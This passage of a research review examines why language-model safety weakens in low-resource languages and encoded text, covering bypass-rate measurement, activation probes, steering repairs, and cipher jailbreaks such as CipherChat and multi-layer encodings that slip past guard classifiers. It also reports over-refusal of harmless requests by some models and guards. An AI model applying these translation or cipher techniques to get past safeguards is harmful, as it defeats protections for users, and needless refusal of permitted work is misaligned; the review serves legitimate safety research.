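- γL, how much harder language L is for models in general
- τᵢL, how much harder this request is in language L than its English difficulty and the general effect of the language would predict
- αᵢ, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a model has an ability of 2, a request has a difficulty of 0.5, and α is 1. The model responds safely in English with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. If Swahili is harder in general (γ = 0.3) and the model is slightly weaker in it (δ = −0.2), the probability falls to σ(1.0), or 73%. If this request also has a problem of its own in Swahili (τ = 1.5), the probability falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%. A developer would respond to a low δ with more safety training in Swahili,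 and to a high τ by examining the request itself.

The equation alone cannot determine all these values. If γ for Swahili went up by 1 and τ went down by 1 for every Swahili request, the predictions would be the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in every language and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pushes the other τ values towards zero unless there is strong evidence against it. In simulations, the method for choosing the 40 requests worked well when requests were harder in some languages and easier in others, but failed when half of them were harder in every case. The estimates of θ are more reliable than the split between γ and τ.

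Using one θ per model makes sense only if a model that refuses one kind of harm tends to refuse others. The MultiJail results clearly showed this pattern, but the XSafety results only just met the researchers' threshold for it.

In the fitted model, GPT and Claude were generally less safe outside English (negative δ), while Grok and DeepSeek were generally safer (positive δ). The low-resource languages also had more requests with a high τ. By the researchers' measure, 44% of requests were disproportionately hard in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. So many models did better overall in these languages, but individual requests were more likely to cause unexpected failures.

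Some of these apparent failures came from faults in the dataset. The Bengali translation of a question about stealing a car rendered "hot-wire" as "warm". The judge rated only 43% of models' replies to it as safe, although explaining how to warm up a car is harmless. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations can account for some extreme cases but not for the general pattern.

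The full equation predicted results well when the researchers held out an entire language, but when they held out an entire family of models, it did worse than looking up the average for each request and language. A developer could use it to find suspicious requests in a test set, but it is not a reliable way to predict how a model from a company outside the data will behave.

### Requests that a model handles safely in English

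Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For requests that a model had answered safely in English, he measured how often the same model gave an unsafe reply to the translation. This conditional bypass rate averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

Conditioning on refusal in English excludes harmful requests that the model already answers in English, because translation has not bypassed anything in those cases. But the resulting rate does not measure the gap between languages.

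Suppose a model fails at random on 20% of requests in English and, independently, on 20% in Zulu. Out of 100 requests, it handles 80 safely in English and fails on 16 of those 80 in Zulu. The conditional bypass rate is therefore 16/80, or 20%, even though the model is as safe in Zulu as in English. Starting from Zulu would give the same rate for English "bypassing" the model's Zulu safeguards.

Sending the English requests a second time would reveal the problem, because in this example 20% of those that were safe on the first attempt would fail on the second without any translation. If the model's failures depended entirely on the request, the second English run would produce no new failures, and a 20% rate in Zulu would be evidence of a language effect. Most models probably fall between these two cases. Researchers can estimate the effect of language by subtracting the failure rate of the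 repeated English run from that of the translated run.

For the same reason, a model can have a positive bypass rate even if it is safer in the low-resource language than in English. Grok failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. If those failures had been independent, its conditional bypass rate in Bengali would have been 12.3%.

Migone recognises that the measure has limits. When he calculated it from the same replies with three conditioning schemes that should all estimate the same quantity, nine of the ten models changed rank. A small difference in bypass rates is therefore a poor reason for a buyer to choose one model over another.

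Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, a company that provides multilingual data and testing, so he has a commercial interest in the subject (Welo Data, 2026). Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same experiment. It reports that the rate of unsafe replies rose outside English by 20 to 25 percentage points in the most affected group of models, about 15 in another, and 6 to 9 in a third. In a fourth group, the rate changed by less than 6 points, so the models were unsafe about equally often in every language. Such a model could have a high conditional bypass rate for the reason given in the example.

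Welo Data also found that languages from the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families had 60% to 90% higher odds of an unsafe reply than low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate of unsafe replies in an Indo-European language were 20%, that increase in odds would raise it to between 29% and 32%. In the later paper, Migone notes that the ordering of language families shared by the models is confounded with translation degeneracy, because the machine translations broke down more in some families than in others. The models also differed in how strongly they followed this ordering, and those differences remained after all his statistical controls. It is therefore safer to conclude that models differ in which languages they handle badly than that Niger-Congo languages themselves make models unsafe.

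### Why the three studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Marx and Dunaiski | Zhang and colleagues | Migone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 16, in 61 configurations | 10 |
| Low-resource languages | Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa, isiZulu | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 78 |
| Translation | Google Translate, keeping only the best results | MultiJail's own translations | commercial machine translation, according to Welo Data |
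| Measure | harmful replies as a share of all replies | unsafe replies as a share of valid replies, ten per request | unsafe replies to requests that were safe in English |
| Main result | at most 17.4% in single messages | 2.3% to 28.1% per configuration, across all languages | 21.9% to 44.4% per model |

Migone's method counts only requests that got a safe reply in English, which would normally lower the bypass rate. Requests that fail in English are usually hard to refuse, so they are also more likely to fail in Zulu. The unconditional failure rates in his experiment were therefore probably higher still. The measure can explain why a high bypass rate is compatible with no gap between languages, but Migone's much higher figures must have another cause.

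The difference in languages is a likely explanation. Bengali has far more digital text than most of the 78 languages in Migone's experiment, and Yong and colleagues classified it as mid-resource. Swahili makes up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, far less than English but almost fourteen times as much as isiXhosa. A model may refuse reliably in Bengali because it saw enough Bengali in training, so those refusals are weak evidence of how it would behave in Luo.

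Poor translation could raise or lower the success rate. It lowers the rate when the model can't understand the request, as seems to have happened with isiXhosa in the longer conversations. It raises the rate when it turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the judge still counts the answer as unsafe. Marx and Dunaiski avoided the worst translations by discarding about 85% of the MultiJail requests. The requests they kept may have been unusually short or plainly worded, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise as harmful.

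The choice of requests probably also affects the results. Welo Data's test included controversial and safe prompts alongside harmful ones, in categories such as medical advice and misinformation. If a model answers an innocent medical question wrongly in a language it handles poorly, a judge might reasonably call the reply unsafe, even though the model has not been jailbroken. Even in MultiJail, 14% of the English requests looked mostly harmless when Zhang and colleagues had a model rate them. Errors by the automated judges, which may vary by language, add to the uncertainty.

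The result can depend on which models are tested. Zhang and colleagues would have confirmed the view from 2023 if they had tested only GPT models, but would have concluded that English was the dangerous language if they had tested only Grok.

### Which findings depend on the model

In their review of 50 papers, Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a safety gap persists between high- and low-resource languages. This fits most research up to that point, especially on small open models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), for instance, reports that four such models refused between 83% and 100% of harmful requests in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused every request in English but only 7% in Somali.

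However, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) warns that a lower refusal rate alone is not evidence of a bypass. Llama's 93-point drop in refusals is therefore an upper limit on the increase in successful Somali requests.

The direction of the gap depends on the model family and sometimes on the set of requests. The choice of low-resource language can matter just as much. Among the open-weight models in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model succeeded 24.4% of the time in Albanian and 2.8% in Amharic, while attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 0.6% of the time in Albanian and 9.4% in Amharic. A tester who used only one of these languages would therefore rank the two models differently depending on which one they chose.

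A model can have a low attack success rate in every language, but it may also refuse more harmless requests. In the same experiment, attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss succeeded only 0% to 1.9% of the time across languages as different as Amharic, Basque and Chinese. The model also refused many harmless requests in every language, so its near-zero rates partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

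Across families, a safe reply in English seems to be weak evidence that the model will handle the same request safely in another language, even when the model is safer on average in that language. Replies in low-resource languages also seem to be less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more likely to refuse a request on some attempts and answer it on others in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in high-resource languages. Many tests allow only one attempt per request, which makes them least reliable in low-resource languages, where developers also have the least other evidence.

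Misunderstanding was common in GPT-4's replies in Hmong in 2023, but Zhang and colleagues found signs of it in only 0.32% of GPT-4.1 mini's replies in Javanese and in none of its replies in the other languages. As models learn more languages, misunderstanding will stop fewer attacks, and safety in those languages will depend more on whether the model has learned to refuse.

Language also appears to matter less than the form of the attack. In Marx and Dunaiski's experiment, no model gave harmful replies to more than 17.4% of single messages in any language, whereas longer conversations in plain English succeeded 73% of the time on average. The two tests used different requests, and the conversations had an advantage because they had worked before, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

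The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training "can degrade" outside English, particularly in lower-resource or mixed languages. This cautious wording fits the evidence better than a fixed percentage would. The evidence on commercial models is also somewhat old. Marx and Dunaiski tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhang and colleagues included newer models, but most were the smaller, cheaper versions that developers sell alongside their leading models.

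## What happens inside a model when refusal fails in another language

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and failed to refuse. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A model that cannot tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones needs to learn more about the language. If it can tell them apart but still answers the harmful ones, a small adjustment may be enough. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two failures by examining the activations of open-weight models.

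### The harmfulness direction

A language model processes text through a series of layers, between 28 and 64 in most of the models discussed here. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually record the activation at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but not yet begun its reply.

The harmfulness direction is the normalised difference between two average activations. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, write it as:

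v = (μH − μN) / ‖μH − μN‖

Here μH is the mean activation over a set of harmful requests, μN is the mean over harmless ones, and the double bars stand for length, so v has length 1. The score for a request with activation h is its projection onto v, calculated by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results.

In a toy model, activations contain only two numbers. Harmful English requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average harmless one scores 1.4. The toy model refuses any request that scores above the midpoint, 3.9.

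In Swahili, the averages are (2, 2.5) for harmful requests and (0, 0.5) for harmless ones, which gives scores of 3.2 and 0.4. The direction still separates the two kinds of request, but a typical harmful request now scores below 3.9, so the model answers it.

Researchers can also edit the activations to test whether the direction affects refusal. Adding v once to the harmful Swahili activation raises its score to 4.2, and the toy model refuses. Subtracting the whole projection from an activation sets its score to zero, so the toy model would answer harmful requests even in English.

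Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If every Swahili score fell by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but the model would refuse fewer requests.

### Harm that is decodable but scores lower

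Aziz and colleagues looked for this pattern in three open models and 23 languages. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it made up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They tested 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, using Google Translate for the non-English versions.

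| Harmful requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages on average. Qwen's refusals in Amharic and Yoruba had little to do with whether a request was harmful. It refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% and 39.8% in Yoruba.

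Aziz and colleagues then calculated a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages. When they removed it at a middle layer, refusals of harmful requests in those languages fell almost to zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. Some combinations of model and language had a high AUROC but few refusals.

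Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, as in the toy example. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones.

The refusal rates may exaggerate the failure to act. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined the request. Some non-refusals may therefore be cases where the model misunderstood the request. Shen and colleagues counted such cases separately in their study of GPT-4.

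### Recalibrating with a few examples

If harmful requests merely score too low, a developer could correct the threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses ten directions from the high-resource languages instead of one. They recalibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The program changes the model's activations but not its weights, adding the harmfulness direction when the classifier flags a request and removing it otherwise.

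They judged the result by refusal selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. For comparison, they adapted two earlier activation-steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, and gave them the same data.

| Method, averaged over six low-resource languages | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
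| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| New classifier, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New classifier with 32 target-language examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST, the stronger of the two competing methods, was no more selective than the unmodified models, so the fairest measure of the repair is its gain of about 20 points over those models.

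Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement without any target-language examples, but Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 with high-resource data alone, then rose to 41.5 with the 32 target-language examples per class. The repair also raised refusals by 44 to 74 points on harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and four related varieties.

The models still did not refuse about a third of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages. In Gemma, 94% of these failures occurred because the classifier labelled the request harmless, which better calibration might fix. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged the request in 68% of the failures, but adding the direction did not produce a refusal. The worst case was Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but Qwen failed to refuse about 62% of those even with the direction added.

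Some of those Amharic replies may have been gibberish. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers read the output of several small models and found severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen 2.5's replies. A corrupted reply is not a refusal under the judge's rules, but it is useless to an attacker.

Aziz and colleagues report that the repair did not harm the models' general ability, because their scores on a multiple-choice test hardly changed. However, the models scored only 23% to 35% before the repair, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could not have revealed much damage.

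### Harm or merely the topic?

A direction can have a high AUROC without detecting harm. The bookseller's assistant, for example, must not give away the endings of detective novels. A probe that separates requests for endings from requests for cake recipes might detect only that the customer is asking about a detective novel. To find out, the engineers would have to test the probe on harmless questions about the same books, such as who published them.

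Aziz and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar collections, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The harmful and harmless requests differ in much more than harm. Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that request length alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.69.

They repeated the comparison with XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. For each set of requests, they trained a probe on English activations alone and tested it on translations into nine languages. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

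| Language | AdvBench against Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. The direction Aziz and colleagues used may therefore respond partly to topic or wording, which survives translation better than the distinction between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

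Poor translation could also explain part of the drop. XSTest uses words that have both a violent and an innocent meaning, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. A translator that picks the violent meaning would make the harmless request harmful. Balani and Panda checked their translations by converting them back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two. This is good evidence that translation isn't the whole explanation, although the same system translated in both directions, so the check could have missed some errors.

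At one point the paper describes the 200 harmful requests as safe. This is probably a writing error, since the numbers match XSTest's own division into 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

Even in English, probes can confuse a request's topic with its harmfulness. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained difference-of-means probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. Across five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. With thresholds chosen on the original data, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The repair by Aziz and colleagues uses a more elaborate classifier, but they too used everyday instructions to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. The 12.7% rate they report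 may be far too low for people such as security researchers or nurses, who ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

### Minionese and its four rewritings

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, avoided the problem of unrelated topics by pairing each of 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with a harmless version of similar length and structure. They translated the pairs into 18 languages in four resource tiers and rewrote them in four ways:

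- standard translation of the whole request
- code-switching, which translates only the words that differ between the harmful and harmless versions and leaves the rest in English
- transliteration, which puts a translated request into another script
- translationese, which translates a request into the language, back into English and into the language again

The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. With standard translation, Llama's average attack success rate was about 8% in the first language tier and over 70% in the third and fourth. The rate reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

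With the four rewritings combined, refusals fell sharply between the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Llama mostly refused in 75% of the second tier's combinations of language and rewriting, but in 31% of the third tier's. The share fell from 88% to 50% for Qwen and from 75% to 31% for Aya.

Each of these tiers has four languages, so 31% is five combinations out of 16. Swahili did unusually badly, and Aziz and colleagues would have put it in the lowest group. But even if none of the refusing combinations were in Swahili, the share for the other three languages would be 42% for Llama and Aya and 67% for Qwen, still lower than in the second tier. The drop is real for these languages, though a different selection might have made it look more gradual.

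Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. They excluded incoherent replies, but only by checking the language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would still count. This matters most for code-switching, which succeeded 82% of the time in Yoruba on Llama, because the words that make the request harmful are the ones in Yoruba. For example, if the model can't interpret the Yoruba words for what a letter should urge, it may write a friendly letter, and the attack will count as a success.

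The transliteration results are also hard to accept as they stand. The success rate was very high for some languages with non-Latin scripts, such as 99% for romanized Korean on Llama, but it was 0% for Scottish Gaelic on Qwen, compared with 90% for standard translation. Scottish Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanizing it should change very little. A fault in the rewriting or scoring seems more likely than a real defence.

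Probes trained separately in each language decoded harmfulness well in the first three tiers, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. In the third tier, the models therefore often failed to refuse requests even though the requests' harmfulness was present in their activations. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in the late layers of all three models.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

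Aziz et al. and Ifebi et al. agree that a model can encode the difference between harmful and harmless requests and still answer the harmful ones. Their agreement is more convincing because the matched pairs in *Minionese* make it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting the topic. The agreement extends at least to moderate-resource languages such as Hindi and Turkish.

For the languages with the least text, *Minionese* reports near-chance results, while Aziz and colleagues found that even their weakest low-resource results, which included Yoruba, were far above chance. Two differences in method could explain this. Aziz and colleagues measured at middle layers, while the near-chance results come from late ones. Their harmful and harmless requests also differed in topic, whereas the matched pairs in *Minionese* differ by only a few words, which a small model may not know in Yoruba. If Google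 Translate gave both requests in a pair the same translation, no probe could separate them.

A developer could find out which difference matters by having native speakers correct the translations, then applying the direction from high-resource languages to the *Minionese* pairs at the middle layers. The XSTest results suggest that the AUROC would fall, perhaps sharply in the weakest languages.

Oppong and colleagues provide more evidence of weak recognition. They took the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests in English, and calculated how much of it remained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In the toy example, the differences are (3, 4) in English and (2, 2) in Swahili, so the share is (3 × 2 + 4 × 2)/(3 × 3 + 4 × 4), or 56%. In real models, it was below 10% for most combinations. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Harmful and harmless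 requests can still be well separated when the share is small, if scores vary little within each group. But several shares were negative, including Swahili in Qwen, which means that harmful requests scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. The Qwen result is difficult to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who used a Qwen2.5 model and almost the same layer but different requests.

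Neither Oppong and colleagues nor Ifebi and colleagues edited the activations, so their evidence is correlational. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) edited the activations of Qwen2.5 14B. Adding the refusal direction calculated from English requests made the model refuse more harmful requests. The share it did not refuse fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests had almost no effect, even on requests in the same language.

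The contrast "action failures, not representation failures" is therefore too sharp. The model seems to encode harmfulness in languages it handles fairly well, but often fails to act on it. In the languages it handles worst, it may encode little more than the topic, and recalibration cannot then supply the missing distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

### LASA and the layer where languages meet

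In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make safety training in a few languages carry over to others. They gave models the same requests in several languages and measured, layer by layer, whether the activations clustered by language or by meaning. Activations in early and late layers clustered mainly by language, while those in some middle layers clustered by meaning. They use the term "semantic bottleneck" for the layer where meaning dominates most. It was the 14th of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and fell between 43% and 68% of the way through each of the seven models they examined.

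For LASA, they then trained a small guard classifier on the activations at that layer to separate harmful from harmless requests, using only English, Chinese and Korean. Finally, they trained the chat model to follow the classifier's verdict. When the classifier detects harm, the program inserts a short text before the reply, telling the model to refuse in the user's language.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over two benchmarks. "Best ordinary training" is whichever of six standard methods, trained on the same three languages, had the lowest average.

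| Model and training | All ten languages | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 24.7% | 52% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best ordinary training | 4.4% | 22% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LASA | 2.8% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 18.8% | 71% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, best ordinary training | 7.0% | 50.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LASA | 4.1% | 19% | 10.5% |

Ordinary training produced most of the fall in average success rates and did nearly as well as LASA in Bengali. LASA improved on it mainly in Swahili, especially on Qwen. The choice of layer seems to matter, because with the classifier at Llama's last layer, the average success rate was 8.0%, worse than with the best ordinary training.

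The judge, GPT-4o, was also least reliable in Swahili. It agreed with people on 80% of a small sample of Swahili replies and on at least 95% in every other language. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain a fall from 50.5% to 19%, but they make the exact size of the improvement uncertain.

A classifier that flagged too many requests would also lower the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues found no loss of general ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation, but these tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a related method that trains the internal pathways languages share. In its tests on harmless requests, the trained model refused about as rarely as the original.

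LASA's success in Swahili suggests that the model already had some ability to recognise harm in that language, since the classifier had no Swahili training data. The classifier also depends on how well the model knows the language. Across the Qwen2.5 series, its Swahili accuracy rose with the model's score on a Swahili general knowledge test, then levelled off. LASA is less effective when a model has to work out the harmful meaning in several steps. On requests in which emoji only hinted at the meaning, attacks succeeded 11% of the time against LASA and 4% against one of the ordinary training methods.

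### How far the findings extend to larger models

Aziz, Ifebi, Oppong and their colleagues all experimented on open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The existence of a shared-meaning layer is the finding most likely to hold for larger models, because Yang and colleagues observed it in models with up to 32 billion parameters. LASA also kept the average attack success rate at about 4% across that range.

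The mix of the two failures will probably change with model size. A larger model usually knows more Swahili, so it should be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and more of its remaining failures should be failures to act on that difference. Specific numbers, such as the threshold shift or the 32 examples, are unlikely to carry over, since they already differed considerably between Llama and Gemma.

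A lower harmfulness score outside English also can't explain how every commercial model behaves. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok and DeepSeek models were often less safe in English than in Bengali or Swahili, the opposite of what a lower score would produce. The developers could check whether the scores shift the other way in these models, but outsiders can't do this for closed models such as Grok because they have no access to the activations.

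Most of these measurements were taken at the end of the prompt, so they could also miss what happens in models that reason before answering. Such a model might translate a Swahili request into English during its reasoning and recognise the harm only then. Yang and colleagues ran their newest models, the Qwen3 series, with reasoning switched off.

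## Why encoded text is hard to screen

Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter cannot flag a request it cannot decode. This is a problem when the chat model can decode the text but the guard classifier in front of it, usually a smaller and cheaper model, cannot.

Guards use less compute than chat models because every message passes through them, so a slow guard delays every reply and an expensive one adds to the cost of each. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that Llama Guard 4, the largest of Meta's open guard models, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chat models.

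A guard also has less time than a chat model, because it usually gives its verdict at once, whereas a chat model can write out the decoded text step by step before answering. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded letter from 1809 in six hours. No provider could hold every message that long for a guard to check.

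### Capability cuts both ways

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to study this problem. In its method, CipherChat, the user and the model converse in a cipher. The system prompt explains the cipher and gives three encoded examples of harmful answers. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 on requests about crime. People checked 50 replies per cipher and counted those that were natural and relevant as valid. GPT-4 judged which replies were unsafe. A dash means the model produced too few valid replies to measure.

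| English cipher | Valid, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Valid, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed alphabet | 0% | 24% | – | – |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Letter shift | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| ASCII character codes | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
| "SelfCipher" (plain English) | 100% | 96% | 38.2% | 70.9% |

GPT-4 could use more of the ciphers than GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave more unsafe replies, as mismatched generalization predicts. Across all 11 categories of harm, ASCII codes led to unsafe replies 23.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% with GPT-4.

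SelfCipher, in the last row, complicates this explanation. Its prompt describes the conversation as being in a cipher, but everything is in ordinary English. It worked about as well as ASCII codes, while the harmful examples alone, without the talk of ciphers, produced unsafe replies from GPT-4 only 1% of the time. Much of CipherChat's effect may therefore come from combining the role with the examples, not from the encoding. This matters for screening because a guard can read SelfCipher's text but may not be able to read the ciphers. CipherChat also relies on control of the system prompt, which users of ordinary chat sites don't have.

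A model that cannot decode a request may give a harmless reply by accident. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes small open models that reported decoding a Base64 request and then answered a different question. Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to a request about attacking a database. The study classes such replies as comprehension failures rather than safe replies.

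Decoding a request does not settle what the model does next. The chance that an encoded request succeeds is roughly

P(success) = P(model decodes the request) × P(model complies, given that it has decoded it)

Suppose a weak model decodes 10% of requests and complies with 90% of those, so the attack succeeds 9% of the time. A better model decodes 80% and complies with 60% of those, which gives 48%. A third decodes 99% but detects the harm in most of them and complies with only 5%, which gives about 5%. These invented figures show why the success rate can rise and then fall as models improve.

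*Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) tested eight models on encoded instructions that an AI agent might encounter. It also found that recovering an instruction and acting on it were separate matters. Adding a second layer of encoding raised the attack success rate for three models and lowered it for five. An attacker therefore cannot rely on adding layers until the guard misses the instruction, because the chat model may stop recovering or following it first.

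### Refusing requests and withholding harmful text

Maskey and colleagues separated two kinds of safety that an attack success rate combines. Instruction refusal means declining a harmful request. Generation safety means not producing harmful text, even when the instruction looks harmless.

Models had to decode text but not act on it. The test for each cipher used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful requests and 100 openings of harmful answers. Decoding a harmful request only reveals what somebody asked, but a model that decodes a harmful answer writes the harmful text itself. If a model decodes harmless texts more accurately than harmful ones, the gap suggests that its safety training is interfering.

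The table shows how often each model recovered the exact text, averaged over the letter shift, the reversed alphabet, Morse code and Bacon's cipher.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

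GPT-4o decoded harmful answers almost as often as harmless texts, so it showed hardly any generation safety on this test. Claude held back more than GPT-4o, but it did so more on requests than on answers. Maskey and colleagues consider this backwards, because they see refusing to decode a request as over-caution. Gemini's safety can't be judged from its identical scores, because it could decode hardly anything.

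Some of the gaps may come from decoding mistakes rather than refusals. With the letter shift, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% on harmless texts to 64% on harmful requests, and a measure of overlapping wording fell just as far, from 1.00 to 0.65, as would happen if Claude refused about a third of the requests outright. With the reversed alphabet, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but the overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so Claude had decoded most of the text and got a few words wrong. Maskey and colleagues attribute such partial results to safety training, but decoding mistakes could produce them too.

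The harmful answers were also only short openings, so a model that reproduced one had failed to refuse but had not necessarily disclosed anything useful to an attacker.

### How guards perform on encoded text

Maskey and colleagues then added several safeguards to GPT-4o and repeated the test. Each cell gives the percentage of exact matches for harmless texts, harmful requests and harmful answers, in that order. An ideal safeguard would leave the first figure high and make the last one low.

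| Safeguard | Letter shift | Morse code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 76 / 95 | 86 / 86 / 89 |
| Perplexity filter on the input | 10 / 6 / 4 | 90 / 86 / 90 |
| Llama Guard on the input | 88 / 73 / 93 | 85 / 87 / 91 |
| Llama Guard on the output | 91 / 7 / 23 | 87 / 13 / 22 |
| GPT-4o checks its own reply | 94 / 10 / 5 | 88 / 8 / 3 |

Llama Guard made almost no difference when it screened the encoded input, but it stopped most of the harmful text when it screened the output, where GPT-4o had turned the cipher into English. This is good evidence that the guard missed harmful input mainly because the text was encoded. The same problem limits output screening in a conversation like CipherChat's, where the reply is also in cipher.

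Both output checks blocked decoded requests about as strictly as decoded answers, so a school moderator who wanted to know whether a coded message contained a threat would often get no help.

The perplexity filter blocked text with shifted letters whether or not it was harmful, but let Morse code through. The Morse code result fits the low perplexity that Liu and colleagues measured for Morse in their work on FlipAttack.

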